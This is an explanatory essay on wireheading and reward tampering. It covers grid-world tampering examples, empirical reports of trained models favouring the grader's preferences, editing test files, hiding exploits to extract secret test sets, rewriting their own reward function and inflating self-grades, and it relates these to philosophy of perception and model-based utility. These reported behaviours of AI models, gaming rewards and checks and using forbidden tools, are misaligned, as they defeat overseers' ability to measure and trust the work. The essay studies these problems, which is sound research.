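The common name for this behaviour is *wireheading*, after an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954. Rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a button to stimulate themselves and neglected to eat. Researchers now use the word for several different things. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering by which part of the process the agent interferes with.

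In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ and $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$, fix the reward for each kind of object at $+1$ or $-1$. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent can flip the settings by walking onto the tiles that hold them. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

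In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the reward program unchanged but falsifies its inputs. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only the four tiles to its top right, and the reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, so it gets the most reward by filling the view with fakes and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues equate this problem with the delusion box.

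There is a known remedy for reward function tampering, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function. Let $\theta_t$ be the settings in force at step $t$, and $k$ the step at which the agent is deciding. An ordinary agent maximises the left-hand sum, and Schmidhuber's maximises the right-hand one:

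$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_k).$$

The difference is clear from three plans for the apricot system. Suppose its reward program gives 1 for a camera frame that shows an apricot on the plate and 0 for any other frame. As before, fetching an apricot has a 90% chance of working, and taping a photograph of one over the lens has a 99% chance. The system can also edit the program to always return 100.

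| Plan | Expected reward received | Expected score under the present program |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an apricot | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Edit the program and leave the plate empty | 100 | 0 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens and leave the plate empty | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Judging by the present program makes the edit worthless, because that program gives 0 to a frame with an empty plate. But the photograph still gets full marks, because the frame does show an apricot on a plate. Ring and Orseau likewise point out in a footnote that Schmidhuber's design would not stop an agent from using the box. Protecting the objective from change doesn't help if the objective is about the wrong thing to begin with.

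Even for reward function tampering, the remedy has a side effect. If an agent foresees that a changed reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect its current function, including any mistakes in it. In the grid world, the settings wrongly reward rocks at first, and the user corrects them if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees the effect of this correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as though it would always follow its current function, even if the settings change. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to change the settings itself. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Both results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.

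One solution to input tampering still defines the objective over the agent's history of actions and observations, but it is hardly practical. If a fixed sequence of actions reliably does the job, a reward function can check the history and give reward only while the agent has followed that sequence exactly. In the grid world with the fake diamonds, the agent would get its reward for moving one step up, one step right and then standing still. Everitt and colleagues concede that anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the behaviour directly. People usually give a machine an objective because they don't know the best way to achieve it.

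An agent that falsifies its own camera can no longer use it to find its way around, so it also has a reason not to tamper with its inputs. That reason does not apply when the reward comes through a separate channel. The apricot system, for example, can hold the button down and still see.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

The agents discussed so far maximise reward by construction, because their decision rule picks the action with the largest total expected reward. But the systems that companies train are neural networks, and it's less obvious that the argument applies to them. In the usual kind of training, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone aim at it. If the apricot system got its rewards by fetching apricots and never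 touched the button, training strengthened fetching. The system could later work out what the button does and still have no inclination to press it.

This is a good objection to the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximisers by definition. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* extends it to systems that plan ahead. Such a planner can't look up the true reward for an imagined future, so it relies on a learned estimate of how good that future is. The learning procedure changes the estimate only when a reward differs from the prediction, and it credits whatever the system was representing around that time. Suppose a child learns that sweets predict a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict it equally well. By then the reward is no surprise, so the idea of those brain signals gets no credit. The essay therefore predicts at most a *weak*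 wireheading drive, a preference for more reward when other things are equal, and not a *strong* one, in which only reward matters.

This protection lasts only as long as apricots and reward occur together. If the arm even once knocks the button while the plate is empty, the system receives a reward that the apricots didn't predict, and it can start to credit the button. A system that explores widely will have many such accidents.

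The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter, and cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who defended the opposite view, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent trained from scratch has no concept of reward for early training to strengthen, but a language model has read about graders, test suites and reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about them may be among the first things that training strengthens. The objection turns something supposedly true by definition into a question that experimenters can try to answer.

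### Models that follow the grader

The most direct evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues. Their finding that o3 broke promises concerned a single choice between honesty and success, but most of their study used choices that hardly matter, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks.

The researchers trained the grader's preference into the model through thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, because a capable model might have disbelieved a preference stated in the prompt or recognised that it was being tested. Every set of documents also gave users the opposite preference. Otherwise, a model that learned the grader likes double quotes might have inferred that users like them too, and used them to please the users. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants double quotes and users want single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The difference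 in how often the two copies used double quotes measures how far the model favours the grader's preference over the users'.

Højmark and colleagues did this for three such features of style and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. That took 36 trained copies for each of four stages of o3's reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of each other party from the early to the late stages. The relative influence of the other three parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

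They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the files containing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the model based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was only 15 points, against 2 in the original. The documents about quotation marks and similar matters never mentioned editing test files, so training a model to cheat on tests had made it more responsive to the grader in matters unrelated to cheating, at least for gpt-oss-120b.

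To check the method, the researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party every time on short programming problems. On three other tests, however, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to that version's weak training. They also note that the o3 trend comes from one training run, that most of the tasks were short, and that training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

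These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to what earns reward. They are weaker evidence about objectives over inputs than they may appear, because a grader's judgment is not a sensor reading. In ordinary training of this kind, a language model submits its answer, the grader scores it, and the score goes to the training algorithm. The model need not observe the score. A model that tries to satisfy the grader is pursuing something outside its input channels, a favourable verdict, which it has to infer from clues. When the late version of o3 broke its promise, it used a forbidden tool to finish the job and did not falsify any inputs. The experiment found that its aim had moved from what the developers wanted towards what the grader would approve. It didn't test whether such a model would prefer a faked verdict to a real one.

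Other evidence in the study's survey comes closer to interference with the measurement. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grows during training. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence against the view that the grader plays no part in what a trained model does, although a representation can influence behaviour without being the model's final aim.

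### Systems that can set their own score

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment on reward tampering in language models, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks in which gaming the score became steadily more serious, beginning with flattery. Some of the models then committed literal reward function tampering, rewriting their own reward function in a task on which they had never trained. This happened in well under 1% of trials, after training designed to lead towards it. The experiment showed that such behaviour can arise by generalisation, but gave little reason to think that ordinary training would often produce it.

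Africa and Ting (2026) made tampering much easier in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and this grade was its reward. In a second, the model graded itself the same way, but its reward came from an external measure of its answer. In a third, the model did not grade itself.

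They first prove a simple result about such cases. Suppose an action that always secures the maximum reward of 1 is always available, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step. This is the delusion box again, but with no doubt that the box exists. Choosing honest work at any step then lowers the agent's total reward by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much weight the agent gives to the future.

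In training, the models behaved much as the result predicts. On summaries, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, its accuracy reached about 0.20. The average self-grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. Only the difference of about 0.37 is evidence of tampering, since a model has no incentive to inflate grades that don't affect its reward. Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence either, because the measure of accuracy was word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can score low on that. For film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the self-grade exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20.

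This clearly shows that a reward stops measuring the task when the system can write the reward itself. It isn't evidence that the models wanted high grades. The grade was part of their output, and training reinforced high grades because they earned reward. A model could learn to inflate its grades without any representation of reward, as the objection in the second-to-last section allows. Tampering also didn't always replace doing the task. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

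In both the delusion box and the self-grading models, tampering earns more reward than the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a designer can prevent tampering by making it earn less than the task. It used small agents in a grid world, which had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned up to 1. The agents also had three "needs", for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. These needs grew over time, and the agents could relieve them by doing those things. With the needs at levels $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, their total pressure was $D = n_1^2 + n_2^2 + n_3^2$, and any fall in $D$ earned an equal reward.

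Each need started at 0.5, so $D$ started at 0.75. This puts a ceiling on what an agent can earn from its needs. If $D_t$ is the pressure at step $t$ and the episode lasts $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

Every intermediate term cancels, so an agent gains nothing overall by letting its needs grow so that it can relieve them. The penalty for the growth offsets the reward for the relief.

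Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Everitt and colleagues would call this input tampering, because it changes the quantities that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself. Pressing reset at the start earns the full 0.75 immediately, and further presses can't raise the total. An agent that presses once and then walks to the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, earns about 1.7. So the best plan includes a little tampering but also solves the task. Metoyer checked 200 sampled layouts, and every one had a route that solved the task and earned more than 0.75.

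The agents didn't find that plan. They solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

These agents failed to learn the task, rather than learning to prefer the reset to the goal. Their choices were close to random. At the slower of two rates of need growth, they pressed reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from picking among seven actions at random. They usually got as far as the key but seldom opened the door. The loss of useful hints can explain at most part of the reset's harm. An agent whose needs are already at zero does earn almost nothing for picking up the key, but in the setting where Metoyer compared them, agents with no needs, and so no hints, solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset solved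 it in 1 of 20.

The result therefore weakens a reassuring argument more than it supports the delusion-box result. A designer might prove that tampering can earn only a bounded amount and that the best policy does the task anyway, yet still end up with a system that is poor at both tampering and the task. It is unclear how far this generalizes, because the agents were small networks with a partial view of a simple grid, used one standard learning algorithm, and did no explicit planning. A planner that understood the grid would presumably press reset once or twice and walk to the goal.

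Penalising the reset led the agents to solve the task again. They solved it in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. But Metoyer could set a penalty because he knew exactly which action was tampering. For the apricot system, a designer would have to penalise the photograph, the wax fruit, the hand on the button and every other way of producing the right frame or signal without the fruit. Recognising all of them from observations alone is the problem that Chisholm's objection raised.

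## Direct realism and disjunctivism

Suppose the apricot system watches a real apricot through its camera for an hour without moving its arm, while engineers record every frame. The engineers then take the apricot away, reset the system to its starting state and play the recording into the camera's cable. If the camera is the system's only input, its history $h$ is identical in both runs, so an observation-based objective must give them the same score. An objective defined over the external world can score them differently, because the apricot is present only in the live run, even though nothing that reaches the system distinguishes the two.

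Many philosophers have made a similar inference about people. Someone who hallucinates an apricot may be unable to tell that they aren't seeing one, so these philosophers conclude that hallucinating an apricot and seeing one are the same kind of experience. This is the disputed premise in the argument from hallucination. The philosophers who reject it were writing about human perception, so applying their view to a machine's objective requires a separate argument.

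### The common kind claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) calls this premise the *common kind claim*: the experiences involved in true perception, illusion and hallucination all have the same nature. Direct realism alone doesn't require anyone to reject it, since some direct realists explain awareness of outer objects by a state that could also occur in a hallucination. Naive realism is stronger. It makes the object a constituent of the experience, rather as the other person's hand is part of a handshake and not just a cause of it. The common kind claim then has to go:

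1. When someone sees an apricot, the apricot is a constituent of the experience.
2. When someone hallucinates an apricot, no apricot is a constituent of the experience.
3. If the two experiences had the same nature, an apricot would be a constituent of both or of neither.
4. So the two experiences differ in nature.

M. G. F. Martin, the best-known defender of naive realism, explains why a naive realist can't keep the common kind claim by giving the hallucination an object of its own. Speaks (2006) sets out his reasoning in *Martin's case for disjunctivism*. If seeing relates a person to an object, and a hallucination is the same kind of event, then the hallucination must also relate the person to an object. But experiences have ordinary physical and psychological causes, so the right brain stimulation could produce the hallucination and, with it, the object. Since brain stimulation can't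 create an apricot, the object would have to be a sense datum, something that exists only because the experience does. By the common kind claim, people would then be aware of the same sort of thing when they see real apricots. Martin keeps naive realism and the assumption about causes, and gives up the common kind claim.

Speaks objects that Martin's definition of naive realism already rules out an experience of the same fundamental kind occurring without its object. This makes the conclusion nearly one of the premises. The argument shows what a naive realist has to deny, but it gives others little reason to deny it.

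Everyone in this debate agrees that the two experiences have something in common. In both, the subject seems to see an apricot, and may be unable to tell one experience from the other. Martin denies that they share a *fundamental* kind. An event's fundamental kind is the most specific answer to the question "What is it?" When someone sees an apricot, the answer is "a perception of an apricot", which is not true of any hallucination.

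### Hinton on "I seem to see"

Disjunctivism gets its name from a proposal J. M. Hinton made in 1967 about sentences like "I seem to see a flash of light". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism*, Hinton took this sentence to be a compact way of saying that the speaker either sees a flash of light or has an illusion of one. That is a disjunction, a statement of the form "A or B", and either half can make it true. The sentence can therefore be true whether or not there was a flash, without reporting an inner event that occurs in both cases, as it appears to do.

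In an example adapted from Don Locke, "This is an apricot or a wax copy of one" is true of both a real apricot and a wax copy. Its truth in both cases doesn't require a third thing that is neither fruit nor wax. Likewise, "I seem to see an apricot" could be true without describing an experience that seeing and hallucinating share.

Hinton considered the objection that people could hardly mistake one event for the other unless the two shared some evident property. He replied that the events may only *seem* to share one. A person who has the illusion of a flash wrongly believes that a flash occurred.

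Paul Snowdon, who later developed the view, used an example from arithmetic to show a gap in Hinton's argument. "She wrote down 2 or an odd prime" is a disjunction, but it is equivalent to "she wrote down a prime", which names a single kind. So even if "I seem to see" is equivalent to a disjunction, it might still pick out a single kind of event. Hinton showed that ordinary speech doesn't presuppose a common experience, which weakens the case for one but leaves open whether it exists.

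### McDowell and the highest common factor

John McDowell came to disjunctivism through the theory of knowledge. His target in a 1982 paper was what he called the *highest common factor* conception of experience. Haddock and Macpherson, in *Varieties of Disjunctivism*, explain it as the idea that experience never gives a person a better reason for a belief than it gives in cases of deception. Someone who really sees an apricot would then have the same reason to believe in it as someone with a perfect hallucination, namely that it looks as if there is an apricot. McDowell's argument against this idea runs roughly as follows:

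1. Suppose that experience gives the person who sees the apricot no better reason than it gives the person who hallucinates one.
2. Then what experience provides is, in both cases, compatible with there being no apricot. The presence of the apricot lies beyond the experience of both people.
3. Experience is the only means either of them has of finding out whether an apricot is there.
4. A fact that lies beyond a person's only means of finding out about it cannot make the difference between knowing and not knowing.
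5. So neither of them knows that there is an apricot.
6. But people do sometimes know, by looking, that there is an apricot in front of them.
7. So the supposition is false, and in the good case experience gives a better reason.

The better reason is that the person *sees that* there is an apricot, which nobody can do if there isn't one. For McDowell, when it looks to someone as if there is an apricot, either they see that there is one or it merely looks that way. His account of people's reasons for belief does not appeal to an experience common to both cases.

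McDowell denies that fallibility weakens the reasons people have when they aren't deceived. He accepts that someone might be deceived on any occasion when they look, which can make the highest common factor seem unavoidable. But an ability to recognise zebras, though it may sometimes fail, still lets a person see that an animal is a zebra when conditions are suitable and the ability works.

McDowell also sets a demanding standard for the good case. Suppose someone looks at a real tomato in a place full of façades that look just like tomatoes from the front. McDowell says that this person may not count as seeing that there is a tomato, even though there is one in front of them.

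Philosophers most often resist step 4. On an externalist theory such as Alvin Goldman's, whether a belief counts as knowledge can depend on things the believer has no access to, such as how reliable their eyesight is. An externalist can therefore say that both people have the same experience but only one of them knows, because only that person is in normal conditions. So McDowell's argument appeals mainly to people who think that whatever turns a belief into knowledge must be accessible to the believer.

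### Metaphysical and epistemological disjunctivism

Hinton, Snowdon and Martin are mainly concerned with what experiences are, while McDowell (1982) is mainly concerned with what they allow a person to know. *Metaphysical* disjunctivism says that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of mental event, and *epistemological* disjunctivism says that they provide different reasons for belief.

Haddock and Macpherson use an analogy to show how someone could accept the second view without the first. Two red marks on the skin may be exactly alike in themselves, but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn. Similarly, an experience might count as seeing an apricot because of how it came about, even though a hallucination could be just like it in itself. They find nothing in McDowell's 1982 paper that rules this out. In later papers, McDowell moved closer to metaphysical disjunctivism but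 did not make clear why his theory of knowledge needs it.

Martin's version is metaphysical and concerns what experience is like for the subject. He argues that when people attend to their own visual experience, they find only the objects in front of them, such as a piece of fruit and its colour. Naive realists accept this description of true perceptions and hold that only hallucinations mislead people about the nature of the experience. Anyone who rejects naive realism has to hold that all perceptual experiences mislead people in this way.

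Martin says that when a hallucination has the same immediate cause in the brain as a true perception, it is characterised only by the subject's inability to tell it from a true perception by reflection. He considers this a modest view. An event might lack whatever property supposedly makes something an experience of an apricot, even though the subject can't tell it from seeing one. Martin can still count it as an experience of an apricot. His opponents must either say that it isn't one, which is odd, or hold that a careful subject would always notice the missing property. He thinks they have no right to assume such powers of self-knowledge.

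Siegel (2004), in *Indiscriminability and the Phenomenal*, replies that Martin's test would count all of a dog's experiences as the same, because a creature that makes no judgments about its own experiences cannot judge any two of them to be different. Martin answers that the relevant notion is impersonal, and that people can say which of the dog's experiences reflection would tell apart. Siegel objects that the dog is not the one reflecting. She also mentions a virtual-reality version of Escher's impossible staircase. Someone could surely experience that scene, but no true perception could be indistinguishable from that experience, because no such staircase can exist.

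### Three objections

Howard Robinson argued that a scientist could in principle produce a hallucination by activating the same brain processes that occur when someone sees an apricot. The two experiences should then be of the same kind, because the same immediate cause should produce the same effect. Naive realists reject that principle. If the apricot is a constituent of the experience and not only a distant cause of it, the brain process alone isn't enough to produce that experience, just as extending a hand isn't enough to produce a handshake.

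A later version of the objection is harder to answer. Seeing may need more than a brain process, but hallucinating apparently doesn't. The same brain process should therefore produce the same thing, $X$, in both cases. If $X$ explains why it seems to the hallucinating person that there is an apricot, and why they reach for it, then $X$ can explain the same things about the person who sees, which leaves nothing for the real apricot in the naive realist's account to explain.

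Martin responds by denying that anyone can describe $X$ in positive terms. On his view, $X$ is just a state that the subject can't tell from seeing an apricot, and this indistinguishability has its effects only because seeing an apricot would have had them. Similarly, shops accept a forged banknote because they can't tell it from a real one, but that explains why they accept it only if they accept real ones. The reply is coherent, but many philosophers think there must be more to say about a hallucination than what it resembles. Tyler Burge argues that denying a common state also conflicts with how vision science works.

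Crispin Wright argues that disjunctivism doesn't help against scepticism about the external world. A sceptic can grant that you may be seeing a real apricot, and even that you would then be in direct contact with it. But the sceptic can still say you have no right to assume that you are seeing one, since a hallucination would seem the same to you.

McDowell replies that he never offered a proof that people aren't deceived. He claims only to remove one support for scepticism, the inference from "you couldn't tell the difference" to "your reasons are no better than a deceived person's". Removing it shows that people can know things by looking, but not that anyone does on a given occasion. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* argues that even this result is unstable. The inference McDowell wants to block starts from the premise that being deceived and not being deceived are indistinguishable,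 but if people who aren't deceived have a better reason available to them, it isn't obvious that the two cases are still indistinguishable.

**Knowledge without disjunctive appearances.** Timothy Williamson agrees with McDowell that seeing that there is an apricot is a state of mind a person can be in only if there is an apricot, and not a mere appearance plus favourable facts outside the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can accept this and still hold that its *appearing* to someone that there is an apricot is the same state in seeing and hallucinating. People who see the apricot are then also in a state of knowing, which people who hallucinate one are not in. This provides most of what McDowell wanted without Hinton's reading of "I seem to see".

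### The representational theory

The main present-day rival to naive realism is the representational theory, also known as intentionalism, which treats an experience as something like a belief. Two people in different places can each believe that there is an apricot on the plate in the next room. Their beliefs have the same content, meaning that they represent the world in the same way, but if only one of the rooms has the apricot, one belief is true and the other is false. On the usual form of the theory, seeing an apricot and hallucinating one also have the same content, which is accurate for the person seeing and inaccurate for the person hallucinating.

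The representational theory accepts the common kind claim, so Allen (2019) classes it with the sense-datum theory, against naive realism. But the two theories differ over what the good and bad cases have in common. According to the sense-datum theory, the perceiver is aware of an inner item in both cases. The representational theory posits no such item. In the good case, the person is directly aware of the apricot by being in a state that represents it. In the bad case, they are in a state that represents an apricot although none is there, much as a false weather report describes rain that isn't falling.

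Some theories mix the two approaches. Tye (2007) holds that the content of a true perception includes the particular object the person sees, and that the experience is accurate if and only if the object has the properties it appears to have. A hallucination's content can't include such an object, so the two contents differ, but Tye thinks that what the experiences are like can be the same. McDowell also accepts that experiences have content. *Disjunctivism and Realism* quotes him as saying that experiences put people in touch with things precisely by having content in the way they do.

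### Identical inputs and different scores

The counterpart of the common kind claim for objectives is that if two situations give a system identical inputs, the objective must score them alike. In symbols, with $U$ for the score,

$$h_1 = h_2 \;\Rightarrow\; U_1 = U_2.$$

"Indistinguishable" is easy to define for a machine, unlike for Siegel's dog. Two situations are indistinguishable to a machine if it starts in the same state and has the same history in both.

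A single pair of situations refutes the principle. Let $U$ be 1 if an apricot is on the plate and 0 if not. The live run then scores 1 and the playback scores 0, although $h$ is the same in both. This is no more paradoxical than a bet on whether it rained in Lima yesterday. The bet pays out according to the rain, so if two people with the same information about Lima make it in different weeks, one can win and the other lose.

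Disjunctivism would be sufficient to allow an objective defined over the external world, but it isn't necessary, because such an objective assumes only that success depends on the world. If seeing an apricot and hallucinating one are different kinds of state, as disjunctivists hold, then identical inputs don't settle which state a perceiver is in, and an objective could value one state and not the other. A representational theorist says that the two states are alike but only one is accurate, so an objective could reward accuracy. Even a sense-data theorist like Russell could want his physical table mended.

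One can therefore consistently accept the common kind claim and reject its counterpart. Deriving the counterpart from the common kind claim requires the further premise that a situation's value depends only on the experience someone has in it. This premise is about value and does not follow from any theory of perception.

Something like the common kind claim is plainly true of a machine's internal states. If the same software starts from the same state and receives the same frames, it computes the same numbers, leaving aside any random steps. Naive realists dispute Robinson's principle that the same immediate cause has the same effect when it is applied to human experience, but the principle describes how computers work. A designer who based the case for world-based objectives on metaphysical disjunctivism would be relying on a doubtful theory of human consciousness to establish something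 much simpler.

The distinction between seeing and hallucinating also isn't quite the one that the designer of the apricot system cares about. H. P. Grice described a person with a clock in front of them who has a hallucination of just such a clock, perhaps because a neuroscientist is stimulating their brain. The clock is there and it looks as if it is there, but the person doesn't see it. Adding a similar case to the live run and the playback gives three runs:

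| Run | The frames show an apricot | The camera has a live view of an apricot | An apricot is on the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view, apricot on the plate | success | success | success |
| Recording, plate empty | success | failure | failure |
| Recording, apricot on the plate | success | failure | success |

The middle objective is closest to wanting to see an apricot. A system that pursued it would have a reason to repair the cable in the last run and to keep the lights on at night. But someone who only wants fruit on a plate already has what they want, even without seeing it. An objective can be about the world without being about the system's contact with it, and theories of perception are mostly about that contact.

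### The system in the bad case

None of these theories gives the system a way to tell, during the playback, that it is watching a recording. Suppose that before the hour begins the system is 95% sure that the run will be live and gives 5% to a recording with an empty plate, which is odds of 19 to 1. Write $L$ for the live run and $R$ for the recording. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the hour are

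$$\frac{P(L \mid h)}{P(R \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid L)}{P(h \mid R)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(R)}.$$

If a recording is as likely as a live apricot to produce those frames, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. Another thousand hours of watching would not change them.

The system must also act the same way in both runs, because it chooses its actions based on $h$. Scott Sturgeon, arguing for a common state, similarly observes that if a rock seems to be flying towards you, you duck, whether or not there is a rock. A perfectly world-based objective would not make the apricot system act differently in the playback than in the live run.

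Wright's complaint has a practical counterpart in AI design. A designer can't write a program that is certain in the live run and doubtful in the playback, because the program would have to compute different degrees of confidence from the same data. This holds even if McDowell is right that a person who sees an apricot has a better reason to believe it is there than one who hallucinates it. An engineer standing next to the plate can say whether the system was in the good case, but that judgment is made from outside the system.

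Training has the same problem. If the reward depends only on the recorded frames, a real run and a playback get the same reward. If engineers instead look at the plate after each run and score what they find, the system gets a 1 after some runs and a 0 after others, even though its inputs were identical. If 5% of the runs are playbacks, the best it can learn is to predict 0.95 every time.

People can change how often the bad case occurs. If engineers play recordings in half of all runs, the system has little reason to trust its camera even when the view is live, which parallels McDowell's example of the tomato façades. Locking the cabinet that holds the cable would give the system more reason to trust its camera in every live run, even though the frames would look the same.

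A world-based objective still makes a difference to what the system does about its doubts. Suppose the system can push the plate with its arm and watch whether the picture moves, at a cost of 0.02. If the picture stays still, the system knows that it is watching a recording, and it can then fetch an apricot with a 90% chance of success. Without the check, its expected score under the objective of having an apricot on the plate is 0.95. With the check, it is

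$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.9 - 0.02 = 0.975,$$

so checking is worthwhile. A system that scores only whether the frames show an apricot already has a score of 1, and the check could only cost it 0.02. The first system has a reason to find out whether it is being deceived, and the second doesn't. The check works only because a recording can't respond to the arm. Against a simulation that moved the picture correctly, pushing the plate would achieve nothing.

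An objective computed from a latent variable has the same limit. During the playback, the system's model infers an apricot from the same frames as in the live run, so $z$ has the same value in both. The objective can give the two cases different scores only if their histories differ. They differ if the system connected the player itself, because its actions are part of its history. A good model can infer from those actions that the fruit on the screen is no longer on the plate.

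## Objectives computed from a learned model of the world

Hibbard proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then compute its utility from the model's latent variables. He meant this as an answer to the delusion box, which defeats agents that score their own observations.

The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists, so the function can't refer directly to the model's variables. Instead, the designer writes a description, and a matching program searches the model for a latent variable that fits. For "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the program has to find what represents John Smith in the learned model, and then what represents his health. Until some step $M$, the agent pursues a separate training objective that makes it explore. It then switches to the utility function, though Hibbard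 thinks many real agents should keep learning after the switch.

### An agent that could blind itself

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three yes-or-no variables, here called $x$, $y$ and $w$. They change by these rules:

$$x_t = y_{t-1} \oplus w_{t-1} \ \text{(with probability 0.99)}, \qquad y_t = x_{t-1}, \qquad w_t = y_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". In the remaining 1% of cases, $x_t$ takes the opposite value. The agent sees $x$ and $w$ but never $y$, and it scores 1 whenever it guesses $y$ correctly. It can also overwrite what it sees with any values, which gives it a small delusion box. Its actions don't affect the three variables themselves.

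The utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", so the agent's model must come to contain such a variable. The agent can infer one from two facts. First, apart from the occasional flip, the two visible yes-or-no variables usually follow a sequence that repeats every seven steps. Two such variables have only four joint states, so fixed rules using just those two would repeat after at most four steps. Second, when the agent overwrites its view for a while and then stops, the sequence usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the interruption, so its position must be stored in something the agent doesn't observe. Hibbard also used a program to test 1,458 simple candidate models, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence.

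While the agent keeps looking, it knows $y$, because $y_t$ equals the $x_{t-1}$ it has just seen. Suppose it stops looking after step 0 and overwrites every observation from step 1 onwards.

| Blind step | What the guess depends on | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_0$, which the agent saw | 1 |
| 2 | $x_1$, which may have flipped once | 0.99 |
| 3 | $x_2$, which may have flipped once | 0.99 |
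| 4 | $x_3$, which two possible flips affect | 0.9802 |

At the fourth step, the guess is right if neither flip happened or if both did, since two flips cancel out. The probability of this is $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.9802$. The expected score falls to about 0.66 by the hundredth blind step and continues towards 0.5, the expected score for random guessing.

The agent doesn't overwrite its observations, because overwriting even one would lower its utility by 0.01. It would gain nothing in return, since its utility function doesn't include what it sees.

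In Hibbard's second example, the agent does see the variable that matters. The environment redraws it at random every fourth step, and the agent bets on its next value. If the agent sees the current value before each bet, it is certain to win three bets in four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it permanently blinds itself, the average drops to 0.5. Because Hibbard's utility function scores bets against the variable's actual value, the agent does better by continuing to observe it. If the function scored bets against the displayed value, the agent could write its own guess on the display and score 1 every time.

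However, the protection against blinding is only as strong as the agent's need for information, and the agent doesn't need to look all the time. With one look after each redraw, it learns everything there is to learn until the next one, so it would lose nothing by overwriting the other three observations.

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and proves nothing about agents in general. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra give a more general reason in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). They show that the value of acting optimally is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, so an agent expects to do worse when it is very uncertain. Suppose an agent makes a single yes-or-no guess, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it gives one answer probability $q$, it expects to score the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. At $q = 0.5$ it expects 0.5,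 but it would expect 1 if it could look first. Because the value function is convex, free information never lowers the expected score, though it may not raise it.

### What the designer must know in advance

The description in the utility function has to match exactly one latent variable. If the learned model had no unobserved variable, or had two, "the environment variable that is not observed" would not identify a single variable. Hibbard therefore treats the description as an assumption about the environment. He thinks designers can make reasonable assumptions about the physical world, which they know to contain people, buildings and debts. His toy examples avoid the harder problem of how a program finds the right variable among many plausible ones.

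A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write a model-based utility function. Hibbard replies that such a designer couldn't write a good function of observations either, since choosing which camera frames to reward takes some knowledge of what causes them.

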